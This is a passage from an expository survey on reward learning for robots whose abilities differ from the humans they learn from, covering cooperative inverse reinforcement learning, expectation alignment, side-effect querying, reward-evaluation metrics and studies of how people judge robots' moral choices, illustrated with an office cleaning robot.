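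If nobody is there to ask, the robot can do part of the job, such as wiping the lower shelves and leaving the top one for later. This is sensible when the finished part is useful by itself and doesn't stop the person from finishing the rest. It would be a mistake for the robot to empty the top shelf if it then couldn't wipe it or put the things back. Demonstrations that always end with a clean, tidy shelf give little evidence about how bad a half-finished one is, so a designer may have to ask about that separately.

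Stopping scores 0 here. It is a safe default before the robot has started, since the dusting can wait, but stopping halfway, with the pole among the vases, is harder to do safely. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work that remains when someone puts them on a new robot, and they placed none under safe stopping and recovery. They take this to mean that the problem hasn't yet become a central research topic for large robot models, not that it is solved.

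The robot can also leave the shelf to the cleaner. The result is worth 3 points under both rewards, so the robot doesn't need to know which is true. But the scores leave out her time and the risk of climbing on a chair. If counting these would lower the score by more than about 2.1 points, the robot should ask her about the pole and act on the answer. A robot that handed back every difficult job would be of little use to her. When it hands a job back, it should tell her, or she may assume that it has been done.

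### One reward and two sets of actions

Leaving part of the work to a person makes sense only if the robot counts what she does as progress too. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game with this property. The person has one set of actions, A^H, and the robot has another, A^R. In each state s, both choose an action, and the transition law P(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) determines what happens next. Both then receive the same reward,

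R(s, a^H, a^R; θ),

where θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from what she does.

Because the reward depends on both agents' actions together, the best plan may be for the person to wipe the top shelf while the robot wipes the lower ones. The shared reward represents the person's wishes, so a robot that watches her make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

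Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way for her to act, and in their example this is because she and the robot have different abilities. They are making paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items, in any combination. The robot then works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

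Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 from her own output but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

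If the robot could make only 45 of each, its options would be hers multiplied by 45, and her own best choice would also be the right example for the robot. But the real robot makes fewer items in total if it makes only one product, so it needs to learn how strongly she prefers paperclips, even though that doesn't affect what she would make for herself.

The pole example works the same way. If the cleaner would be happy with dusting, she could use the pole herself one day instead of the cloth. That day's result would be one point worse, but with β = 1 a robot that began with an even belief would become 94% sure of reward 1 and know that it could use the pole from then on.

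### How much to read into her actions

The robot can learn still more if it expects the person to teach it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a person and a robot preparing a meal. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. The robot doesn't know which recipe the person has in mind.

In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits at one point instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes her actions literally, as if she thought it already knew the recipe, doesn't work out what she wants, but one that expects her to be informative infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so she must want soup.

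The table shows how often the pair made the right dish when there were four recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses | Robot takes her literally | Robot expects to be taught, and she teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person follows the model that the robot has of her, so the results show how much the two could gain from understanding each other perfectly. Real people may not fit that model, which assumes that the person can tell what the robot currently believes and see its next move before making her own. More than one convention may also work. If she has a red button and a blue one, the pair could agree that the red button means "fetch the red object" or that it means "fetch the blue one", and they fail if each assumes a different rule. Planning is also intractable in general,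 even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not everything that has happened.

Expecting to be taught is also risky when the person isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game where both sides receive the same payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's actions literally does better than a robot that expects teaching from someone who is just doing her work. In the office kitchen, a robot that expects teaching might reason that if the cleaner approved of the pole, she would have shown it by now. But if she doesn't know the robot is watching, it can't infer anything from her not showing the pole. It is therefore safer for the robot to take a person's actions literally when it isn't clear whether she is teaching.

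The robot could instead act so that her ordinary behaviour reveals more. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021) study a robot that commits to a policy and a person who then responds as well as she can. They show that the robot can learn the shared reward efficiently if its choice of policy strongly affects what her actions lead to. For example, if the robot used up the clean cloths on the lower shelves, she would have to choose between the pole and leaving the top shelf dusty. But she would then lose one point if she likes the pole and three if she doesn't, so asking her a question would usually lose fewer points.

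## When the robot can do what the person cannot

The tall robot can wipe the top shelf while standing on the floor, which the short cleaner can't do, and this may be why the office wanted a robot. If it is also strong enough to lift a full cupboard, it could carry one across the kitchen over the heads of people eating lunch. The cleaner would almost certainly object, but a robot that learns only from what cleaners do can't learn this, because no cleaner can lift a full cupboard.

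### Why watching her can't settle it

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and one feature, f, measures how long a heavy load is above somebody's head. Let w be its weight, and let q(c) be the score that option c gets from all the other features. The Boltzmann formula then becomes

P(c\* | r, C_H) = exp(β[q(c\*) + w · f(c\*)]) / Σ exp(β[q(c) + w · f(c)]), with the sum over every c in C_H.

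If f has the same value, k, in every option the person has, the numerator and every term of the sum contain the factor exp(βwk). It cancels, which leaves

P(c\* | r, C_H) = exp(β · q(c\*)) / Σ exp(β · q(c)).

Every value of w now predicts her behaviour equally well, so no matter how long the robot watches, its belief about w will not change unless its initial beliefs link w to another weight. For example, if the designer assumed that people who dislike noise also dislike danger, evidence about noise will shift the belief about w, but only because of that assumption.

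The cancellation doesn't depend on the Boltzmann formula. According to *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter on economists' models of choice, adding the same constant to every option's utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, whatever the researcher assumes about the random part of people's choices. For the same reason, the statistics program Stata estimates one fewer constant than there are options.

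The robot's behaviour therefore depends on its initial belief about w. Suppose that moving the cupboard over people's heads is worth 5 apart from the danger, that f is 1 for this move, and that waiting until the room is empty is worth 4. If the designer never thought of f, w is in effect 0 and the robot moves the cupboard at once. It does the same if it considers w = 10 and w = −10 equally likely and acts on the average, because the average is also 0. If it considers w = 0 and w = −100 equally likely, moving the cupboard at once is worth −45 on average, so it waits.

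If a robot wrongly believed that the cleaner could lift the cupboard, it would take the fact that she never does as a sign that she disapproves of lifting it. It would be right only by luck, since the same mistake about her abilities led it to the wrong conclusion about the top shelf.

Only choices in which f varies provide evidence about w. The cleaner could compare two videos of the robot, one in which it carries the cupboard over people's heads and one in which it doesn't. A crane operator who takes a load round his colleagues when he could swing it over them also provides evidence, though people may hold robots to a different moral standard. But somebody has to think of the danger before they can look for such evidence.

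### Writing a reward for a robot she misunderstands

The cleaner could also write a reward herself. She can mention anything in it, including cupboards, but what she mentions will depend on what she believes the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) builds a theory of written rewards around this belief.

Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the person's model of the robot as D^H, which contains the actions and transition law she thinks it has. The robot's own model is D^R. She also has an *expectation set*, a list of conditions on how often the robot should visit certain states, with later visits discounted. Each condition has the form ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and k is a number between 0 and 1. "Never hold a load over people" means that the frequency of states with a load over people equals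 0. "Get the cupboard to the other wall" means that the frequency of states with the cupboard at that wall is greater than 0. They don't claim that people keep such numbers in their heads.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose under it meets all her expectations in her model. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal under it in the robot's model breaks at least one of her expectations. This can happen because she is wrong about what the robot can do, or because she fails to foresee which policy it will choose.

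A person could give the robot the expectation set directly, but the set may be very long, and people may leave out states they believe are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of the robot jumping onto a table. Likewise, if it has never occurred to the cleaner that the robot could lift a full cupboard, she has no reason to forbid it from carrying one over people.

### Whether a true reward exists

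In a simpler example from the same paper, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act after that. The supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, thinking the left one is safe when the right one is.

By Theorem 1, for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The example with two switches proves this. The paper defines a reward as scoring an action taken in a state. The robot takes no action in the end states, so only the scores for pressing left and pressing right matter. The supervisor accepts the reward only if left scores at least as high as right, but then the real robot may press left and end up in the unsafe state. If right scored higher, the real robot would be safe, but the supervisor would reject the reward because she believes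 pressing right leads to the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function. But their example depends on what the reward can score. If it can score the end states, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the robot presses left in the supervisor's model and right in reality, and reaches the safe state both times. The same reward works in both models even though she is wrong about the switches. The paper's own experiments use rewards on states.

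The theorem can still hold for such rewards. In a different example, the cleaner wants the robot to visit both the sink and the bin. She believes that it will reach the sink first, where it can stay or move permanently to the bin. In reality it reaches the bin first, where it can stay or move permanently to the sink. The robot will move on in her model only if the bin scores higher than the sink, but the real robot will move on only if the sink scores higher, so no reward on these states can do both. If each state also recorded where the robot had been, a reward for having visited both places would work in her model and in reality.

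The theorem is therefore about what a person with a false belief can express in a limited vocabulary. It doesn't rule out her having a single standard for both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan need such a standard, because they count the robot as successful if it meets, in its own model, the expectations she formed in hers.

They also conclude that the theorem rules out *inverse reward design*, a method that treats a written reward as evidence about the true one. This seems too strong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment, and that the true reward needn't have the same form as the written one. A robot that knew the supervisor's mistaken picture could treat it as the training environment. If she wrote a reward for pressing left, the robot could infer that she values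 the safe state, and press right. The theorem does rule out having the robot simply maximize the reward she wrote.

### Working back from what she wrote

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm infers what the writer of a reward may have expected. It handles states she wants the robot to reach and states she wants it to avoid. It assumes that the robot knows her model and that she expects the robot to follow some policy that is optimal in that model.

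The robot first examines the optimal policies for the person's reward in her model. She would have rejected the reward if any of these policies visited a state she forbids or missed one she requires. The robot therefore lists the states that no optimal policy visits as possibly forbidden, and the states that every optimal policy visits as possibly required. These lists contain all her expectations, along with many states she doesn't care about.

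Next, the robot looks for a policy in its own model that satisfies both lists. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask anything. If not, it finds a policy that departs from the lists as little as possible and asks about the states where it departs, such as "Do I need to avoid this?" It repeats these steps until it finds an acceptable policy or establishes that none exists. (As printed, the linear program requires the robot to visit required states with a frequency of at least zero, which is always true, so the paper presumably means some positive amount.)

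This deals sensibly with abilities the cleaner doesn't know the robot has. In her model, the robot can't lift the cupboard, so no policy leads to the robot holding it over someone. If the designer's description of the kitchen includes that state, it goes on the list of possibly forbidden states, and the robot avoids it or asks about it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on simulated grids, where a program answered every question correctly. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each type. They compared the algorithm with a simplified version of inverse reward design that rewarded all the possibly required states, penalized all the possibly forbidden ones and never asked questions.

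| What the person got wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Expectations broken without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether the robot can use a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| where the obstacles are | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| which doors the robot can use | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| where the puddles are | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| which paths are open in a maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The algorithm that asks questions can't break an expectation as long as the robot knows the person's model and she answers correctly. The comparison is weak evidence against inverse reward design, because the simplified version of it skipped the inference about the true reward. Fourteen questions might be too many for a single errand, and the algorithm asked the most when the robot had an ability the person didn't know about.

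Mechergui and Sreedharan's earlier *Goal Alignment* (2024) deals with a person who gives the robot a goal and a plan instead of a reward. A user asks for tea and tells the robot to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb, and the leaves closest to it are poor. It simulates the plan in the user's model and lists everything that would be true at the end, including that it used good leaves and a ladder. The user's full goal must include making tea and may include other items on the list, so the robot asks about particular items. A general question such as "Is that all you want?" would fail because people don't mention what they can't imagine being otherwise, such as tea being made with water.

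The same reasoning would let a tall robot fetch the good leaves without moving the ladder. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, the algorithm asked no questions and found a plan that was sure to satisfy the user. In the other 12, it asked about an average of roughly 28% to 95% of the possible items.

An extra ability can also let a robot skip something that a person takes for granted. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. A guide that knows about the metro can skip both. The tourist saw no need to ask for them because they seemed to be *bottlenecks*, places that every route must pass through.

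Their algorithm collects the bottlenecks from several possible models of the person and asks about them only if the robot can't include them all. On 8 × 8 grids, in three of four environments, it asked 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. As in Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments, no real person answered the questions.

### Avoiding whatever is unfamiliar

A robot could also be wary of anything the evidence doesn't cover. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tests this in a simulated world with grass, dirt and lava. The designer writes a reward that works well on a map without lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the weight cancels, as it did for the cupboard. When the robot meets lava on a new map, it considers many possible weights, plans for the bad ones and stays away. It avoids lava even when it has no lava feature and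 must reason from raw observations.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously. The robot can maximize the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole trajectory, or compare each state's reward with a baseline. Without a baseline, the worst case can depend on a constant added to the reward that the evidence does not determine.

But this kind of caution treats reaching over a dusty shelf with a long arm much like holding a cupboard over people's heads, because the short cleaner can do neither. Suppose that wiping the top shelf from the floor adds 1.5 to the reward, but the robot sees a 1% chance that using its arm this way also subtracts 100. The average gain is 0.5, so a robot that acts on the average outcome wipes the shelf. A robot that plans for the worst case never wipes it, and so does no more for the office than the cleaner can.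 The cleaner's behaviour can't help to choose between these policies, because the 1% can only come from the designer's assumptions.

How much the robot gives up depends on the features it uses to represent the world. If they record only whether each shelf is clean, the top shelf is familiar enough. If they also record how high the arm goes, the top shelf becomes unfamiliar. A robot that works from raw observations may find nearly everything unfamiliar.

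### Asking about side effects

The robot could avoid using its unusual abilities until somebody permits it to. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) sort the features of a building into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The robot treats the last group as forbidden until it gets permission. In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes involve moving boxes or opening a door.

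The robot only needs to ask about features it would change under some possible set of permissions. In the example, this excludes one box and one door that are never worth touching. If it can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question of the same size. In 1,500 simulated trials on a grid with ten carpets, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search and was faster.

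This version assumes that the robot already has a safe way to do the job. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. The robot can always be safe by staying where it is, but it would achieve nothing, so it asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or establishes that none exists.

The order of the robot's questions affects how many it has to ask. Suppose the tall robot has to reach over the worktop to clean the top shelf, and must also move either the toaster or the fruit bowl. It estimates a 50% chance that it is allowed to reach over the worktop, and a 60% chance for moving each object. Starting with the worktop takes 1.7 questions on average, because after a "no" the robot doesn't need to ask about the objects. Starting with the objects, which are more likely to get a "yes", takes 2.24.

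Asking preserves more of the robot's abilities than avoiding everything unfamiliar, but it takes people's time and may require a lot of computation. When Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the 2018 algorithm on their own grids with every feature unknown, it solved none of them within 30 minutes. The robot also can't ask about a danger that is missing from its list of features.

Even a relevant question can get a misleading answer, because the cleaner judges what she pictures, which may be a damp cloth when the robot has only a pole. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes such judgments with a belief function, b, which gives the probability of each trajectory, ξ, that a person thinks may lie behind what she observes, o. If G(ξ) is how good that trajectory is, her judgment is

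Σ b(o)(ξ) · G(ξ), with the sum over every ξ.

The formula also applies to questions. Suppose the robot asks, "May I move the cupboard?" The cleaner is 99% sure that it will wait for an empty room, which is worth 4, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will move the cupboard over people, which is worth −95. The average is about 3, so she says yes. The robot shouldn't take this as permission to carry the cupboard over anyone's head, so its question has to include how it plans to move it.

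### Correcting her picture of the robot

The robot could instead tell people what it can do. Tulli and colleagues describe earlier work on *model reconciliation*, in which a machine explains as briefly as possible how its model of a task differs from a person's. In the example of the two switches, the supervisor only needs to know that the right one is safe to write a reward that works. If the cleaner learns that the robot can lift a full cupboard, she can forbid it from doing so near people. She may also learn about a useful ability, such as reaching the top shelf, and ask the robot to use it.

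This leaves the robot's abilities intact but requires more from the person. A robot with many unusual abilities can't describe them all, so it has to predict which ones she would care about. Even with a correct picture, she may not foresee what the robot will do to maximize her reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions treat the robot's model as the real task, but the robot may be wrong. If it had the switches the wrong way round, its explanation would turn her correct belief into a false one. Where the two disagree about something dangerous, somebody should check the facts first.

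### Keeping to what people do

The last remedy is to limit the robot to actions that people take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a common way to do this, which is to limit how far the robot's policy, π, may depart from a human one, τ. For the choice of an action in a given state, the measure is the *KL divergence*,

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / τ(a)], with the sum over every action a.

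If people never take an action a, τ(a) is 0, and the divergence is infinite for a robot that ever takes it. So any finite limit on the divergence rules the action out.

The order of the two policies in the penalty matters. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trains simulated drivers with the reverse order, D(τ ‖ π). Suppose people take each of two actions half the time, and a robot takes each 45% of the time and a third action 10% of the time. D(π ‖ τ) is infinite because people never take the third action, but D(τ ‖ π) is only about 0.11. The reversed penalty therefore encourages human-like driving without ruling out actions that no human driver takes. This may be enough on the road, where driving like a person is useful because other drivers have to predict what the car will do.

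Even the strict version is only as good as the robot's knowledge of what people do, which usually comes from a learned imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* warns that any simple, unprecedented event can let the agent follow a simple policy that maximizes its reward. With more training data, how far the agent can safely depart from the imitation grows extremely slowly. No cleaner has ever held a full cupboard in the air, so a learned imitation may offer little protection when a robot does.

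This remedy also has the biggest drawback. If the robot may do only what the short cleaner does, it isn't allowed to reach the top shelf from the floor, and it can't climb, so it is less useful than she is. A designer could instead limit the results, allowing any that people could have brought about some other way. This would let the robot clean the top shelf, since a taller colleague can do that. But it would also let the robot move the cupboard, because people could empty it and drag it to the same place. The people eating lunch are in danger while the robot moves the cupboard, so a limit on results doesn't protect them.

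A narrower rule against holding heavy loads over people would prevent it and lose the robot few points. On the rare days when the robot has to move a cupboard, it would lose one point by waiting for lunch to end. A ban on reaching higher than the cleaner would lose it 1.5 points every time the top shelf needed cleaning.

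## Judging the robot's behaviour before it is used

After learning a reward from the cleaner, and perhaps adding a rule about heavy loads, the designer still has to decide whether the robot may start work. A learned reward can score well on the usual measures and still make a robot behave badly. Even if the robot does exactly what the cleaner would do, she may want a robot to behave differently.

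### Three ways to score a learned reward

A reward that is a weighted sum of features can be written w · f(ξ), where f(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ and w lists their weights. In a simulation, researchers choose the true weights, w, themselves, so they can compare them with the weights that the robot learned, w′. One common measure, *alignment*, depends on the angle between the two lists:

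alignment = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖).

It is 1 when both lists have the same proportions. Another measure is *prediction accuracy*, the share of people's choices between trajectories that the learned reward predicts correctly. The third is regret, which in this case means

regret = w · f(ξ_w) − w · f(ξ_w′),

where ξ_w is the robot's best trajectory under the true weights and ξ_w′ is its best under the learned ones. The baseline is the best the robot could have done.

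Regret is closest to what a designer cares about, but calculating it requires the true reward, which nobody has for a real cleaning robot. Prediction accuracy can be calculated from her answers alone, though it depends on which choices she is given.

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, Delft University of Technology, 2023) shows how alignment and regret can mislead. In its small example, a robot drives to a goal at constant speed and chooses how tightly to turn. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The table compares two wrong estimates of these weights.

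| Learned weights (short, smooth) | Alignment | Regret, first goal | Regret, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

Alignment doesn't distinguish the two estimates, although one has over six times the regret of the other on the way to the first goal. Choosing the estimate with lower regret at the first goal, however, means choosing the one that does worse at the second.

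Alignment also depends on the units. If the researchers measured path length in units ten times as large, they would have to multiply its weight by ten to keep the same reward. Both alignments would then rise above 0.99, though the robot would drive the same paths.

### How bad it can get

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that regret has no upper limit unless alignment is perfect. In the kitchen, for example, suppose the cleaner gives equal weight, 0.5, to cleanliness and quiet, and the robot has learned 0.51 and 0.49. Plan X is 100 units cleaner than plan Y but 103 units noisier. X scores 0.53 points higher than Y under the learned reward but 1.5 points lower under the true reward, so the robot chooses X and loses 1.5 points. If both differences were 100 times as large, the robot would still choose X and lose 150 points.

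The theorem assumes that features can grow without limit, but in a real kitchen they are bounded. The loss is never more than ‖w − w′‖ · ‖f(ξ_w) − f(ξ_w′)‖, the error in the weights times the difference between the two trajectories' features. A strong, fast robot can follow trajectories that differ from each other far more than any the cleaner could follow, so an error in the weights that would hardly matter for her may cause a large loss for the robot.

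A second theorem shows that even if a set of weights yields a high share of the best possible reward on a training task, there are test tasks on which it yields a share as close to zero as you like.

To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three planning problems: a mobile robot driving near people, a car on a road with another vehicle, and a robot arm serving drinks. They drew 100 random sets of weights and treated each one as a possible estimate of the others. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 user-task pairs. The table gives average correlations.

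| Problem | Alignment and reward earned | Reward on one task and on another |
|---|---|---|
| mobile robot | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| car | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| serving arm | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The correlations varied widely around their averages. For the mobile robot, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.3 to 0.96, depending on the user and the task. Reward carried over best for the serving arm, but even there the lowest correlation was −0.21. The car's result is better than it looks, because the ranking of estimates on one task had an average correlation of 0.76 with their ranking on another. The estimates were random guesses, not the output of a learning method, so the correlations might be different among estimates that are all fairly good. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing on several tasks, including some chosen to be as difficult as possible for the estimate.

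### Tests on the robot's own trajectories

All of this applies to one robot doing different tasks. When the robot has a new body, it is even less safe to judge a reward by how well it explains the cleaner's behaviour. The clean-shelf reward and the cloth reward explained her behaviour equally well, but one of them made the robot leave the shelf dusty every day.

Asking her to compare videos of the robot is better, but the choice of videos matters. Suppose that 95 out of 100 pairs contrast careful wiping with knocking things over, and only five contrast the two plans the robot is deciding between. A reward that gets the 95 easy pairs right and the other five wrong is 95% accurate, but the robot picks the wrong plan every time. Similarly, in Mattson and colleagues' work with sweeping agents, the reward that was slightly more accurate at ranking recorded videos produced a much worse agent.

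A designer who doesn't know the true reward can still find out how much it matters which one is true. They can plan the robot's behaviour for every reward that fits the evidence, then score each plan under each reward. One example is the robot that can clean only with the brush, with a dusty shelf at the start and a discount factor of 0.9. Using the brush every day scores 9 under the clean-shelf reward and 0 under the cloth reward, while using the cloth every day scores 0 under the clean-shelf reward and 9 under the cloth reward. Planning for the wrong reward therefore scores 0 instead of 9, so the designer has to find out which reward is true.

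This check works only if the true reward, or something close to it, is on the designer's list. The list may leave out a danger nobody thought of, as with the cupboard. People therefore also have to see what the robot plans to do, including the parts no cleaner could do.

### Drivers who want a different driver

Asking people about the robot's behaviour is also useful because they may not want it to behave as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles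 so that nobody would recognize their own driving.

The researchers used features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns to score how defensive each driving style was. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treats about 60 choices as independent when they came from only 15 people. When each task was tested separately, the difference was significant on only two. On another, the average preference was less defensive than the students' own driving, partly because several students had left more room than the "defensive" car.

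Depending on the task, between 80% and 93% of students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify their own style. The style they believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the one they preferred and only 0.40 with their real style. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said it left more room than they would have.

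The simulated car was the same in both sessions, so a difference in ability can't explain the result. Inverse reinforcement learning would have learned how these students drive, which isn't how many of them liked to be driven. Asking them to describe what they want wouldn't have helped much either, because a person who misjudges their own driving can say "drive like me" and mean a style that isn't theirs.

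*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, supports the finding that drivers misjudge their own style. Only 47% of its participants clearly noticed that the car's driving styles differed, although its distance from oncoming traffic varied significantly. People can evidently react to a difference they can't describe. In *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues add that the preferred style depends on the situation and on how much the person trusts the car.

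### Standards for people and standards for robots

In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues studied whether people hold robots and humans to different moral standards in emergencies. In two online experiments, they asked 316 participants about a runaway train that will kill four people unless someone diverts it, killing one other person. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants found the sacrifice more permissible for a robot than for a person. They blamed a person considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost equally for either.

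If people want robots to do something different from what they want other people to do, a reward learned from human behaviour is wrong for a robot. But people may blame robots and humans differently even when they want both to do the same thing. In *AI in the Sky*, participants judged a missile strike that would stop a terrorist but endanger a child. More than 80% said the drone should launch the missile, whether a human pilot or a machine made the decision. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision. *AI in the Sky* attributes this to the pilot's place in a chain of command, which can justify some decisions and not others. A robot could share the pilot's reward in such a case, since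 people wanted the same action from both.

Attempts to repeat the original finding have had mixed results. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found that people in both the United States and Japan blame robots more for failing to intervene. A separate study by Komatsu and colleagues, also described in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found no difference in how wrong participants thought an action was when a person or a robot took it. Three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was a machine.

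Small changes in the question can also affect people's answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O’Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with written stories about people and humanoid robots. At first, participants held the human more responsible when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed words about the agent's state of mind and clarified the question about responsibility, participants held both humans and robots more responsible for good consequences than for bad ones.

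People also don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, human lifeguards were judged no more harshly for one choice than for the other. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, which covers driving, law, medicine and war, Bigman and Gray report that some people would rather the robot didn't decide at all.

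These studies give a designer reason to ask people about robots separately, but they don't provide a correction to apply to a reward learned from people. The difference between how people judge robots and humans varies in size with the story, and some stories show none. The dilemmas studied, such as a runaway train, are also very different from household tasks such as dusting a shelf.

### What a human shape leads people to expect

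A robot's appearance can change these judgments. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes a version of the train experiment with pictures, in which participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing but blamed humans and humanoid robots more for diverting the train. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* reports a University of Helsinki study in which people judged a decision less ethical when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a plain robot did. So people may apply human standards to a humanoid robot but be less forgiving of it than of a human.

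A robot's appearance affects how people expect it to move. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a robot's *medium*, the means by which it acts, from its *form*, what its appearance suggests it can do. We expect a humanoid robot to pick up a box roughly as we would. But the joints of Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas can move in more ways than ours, so it can stand up in ways that no person could. Someone nearby may misjudge where it will move next.

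A robot can feel unsafe without causing any harm, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. For example, a humanoid cleaner whose waist turns all the way round might wipe the shelf in front of it, then swing an arm back to the worktop behind, where somebody thought it was safe to stand. It may never hit anyone and still alarm everybody in the kitchen. The paper suggests making a robot's motion *legible*, so that people can tell early what it is trying to do, and *predictable*, so that it moves as they would expect once they know its goal.

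Van Lier and colleagues propose removing misleading features, such as eyes that can't see, or limiting the robot to movements that suit its form. If a mismatch remains between how the robot looks and what it can do, the maker should explain and demonstrate it. Limiting how the waist moves would make the robot less useful, so a demonstration is better if people will see it before they stand behind the robot. The argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment testing these remedies.

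### Two rewards or one

The reward may depend on who acts. People might want a robot to be gentler than a human cleaner even if both were equally safe. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, question the common assumption that AI should act as people would in its place, because people don't always judge AI and humans alike. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of one person's preferences, and a good assistant may have duties that its user doesn't.

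People may instead apply the same reward to themselves and the robot but believe the risks are different. Suppose that wiping quickly beside somebody's lunch saves time worth 1 point, and bumping into them loses 50. The cleaner thinks she has a 0.5% chance of bumping into them, so working quickly is worth 0.75 points to her. She thinks the robot has a 4% chance, so its working quickly is worth −1. If months of watching convince her that the robot is as careful as she is, she will want it to work quickly too.

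The driving results fit the second explanation fairly well. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control, and *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* suggests that people may accept more aggressive driving as they come to trust the technology. But Basu and colleagues compared driving with being driven, so their study can't show whether the students would have felt differently about a human chauffeur. An experimenter could test this by showing passengers the same ride twice, telling them once that a person is driving and once that a computer is. If passengers want both drivers to slow down, their preference doesn't depend on whether the driver is a machine.

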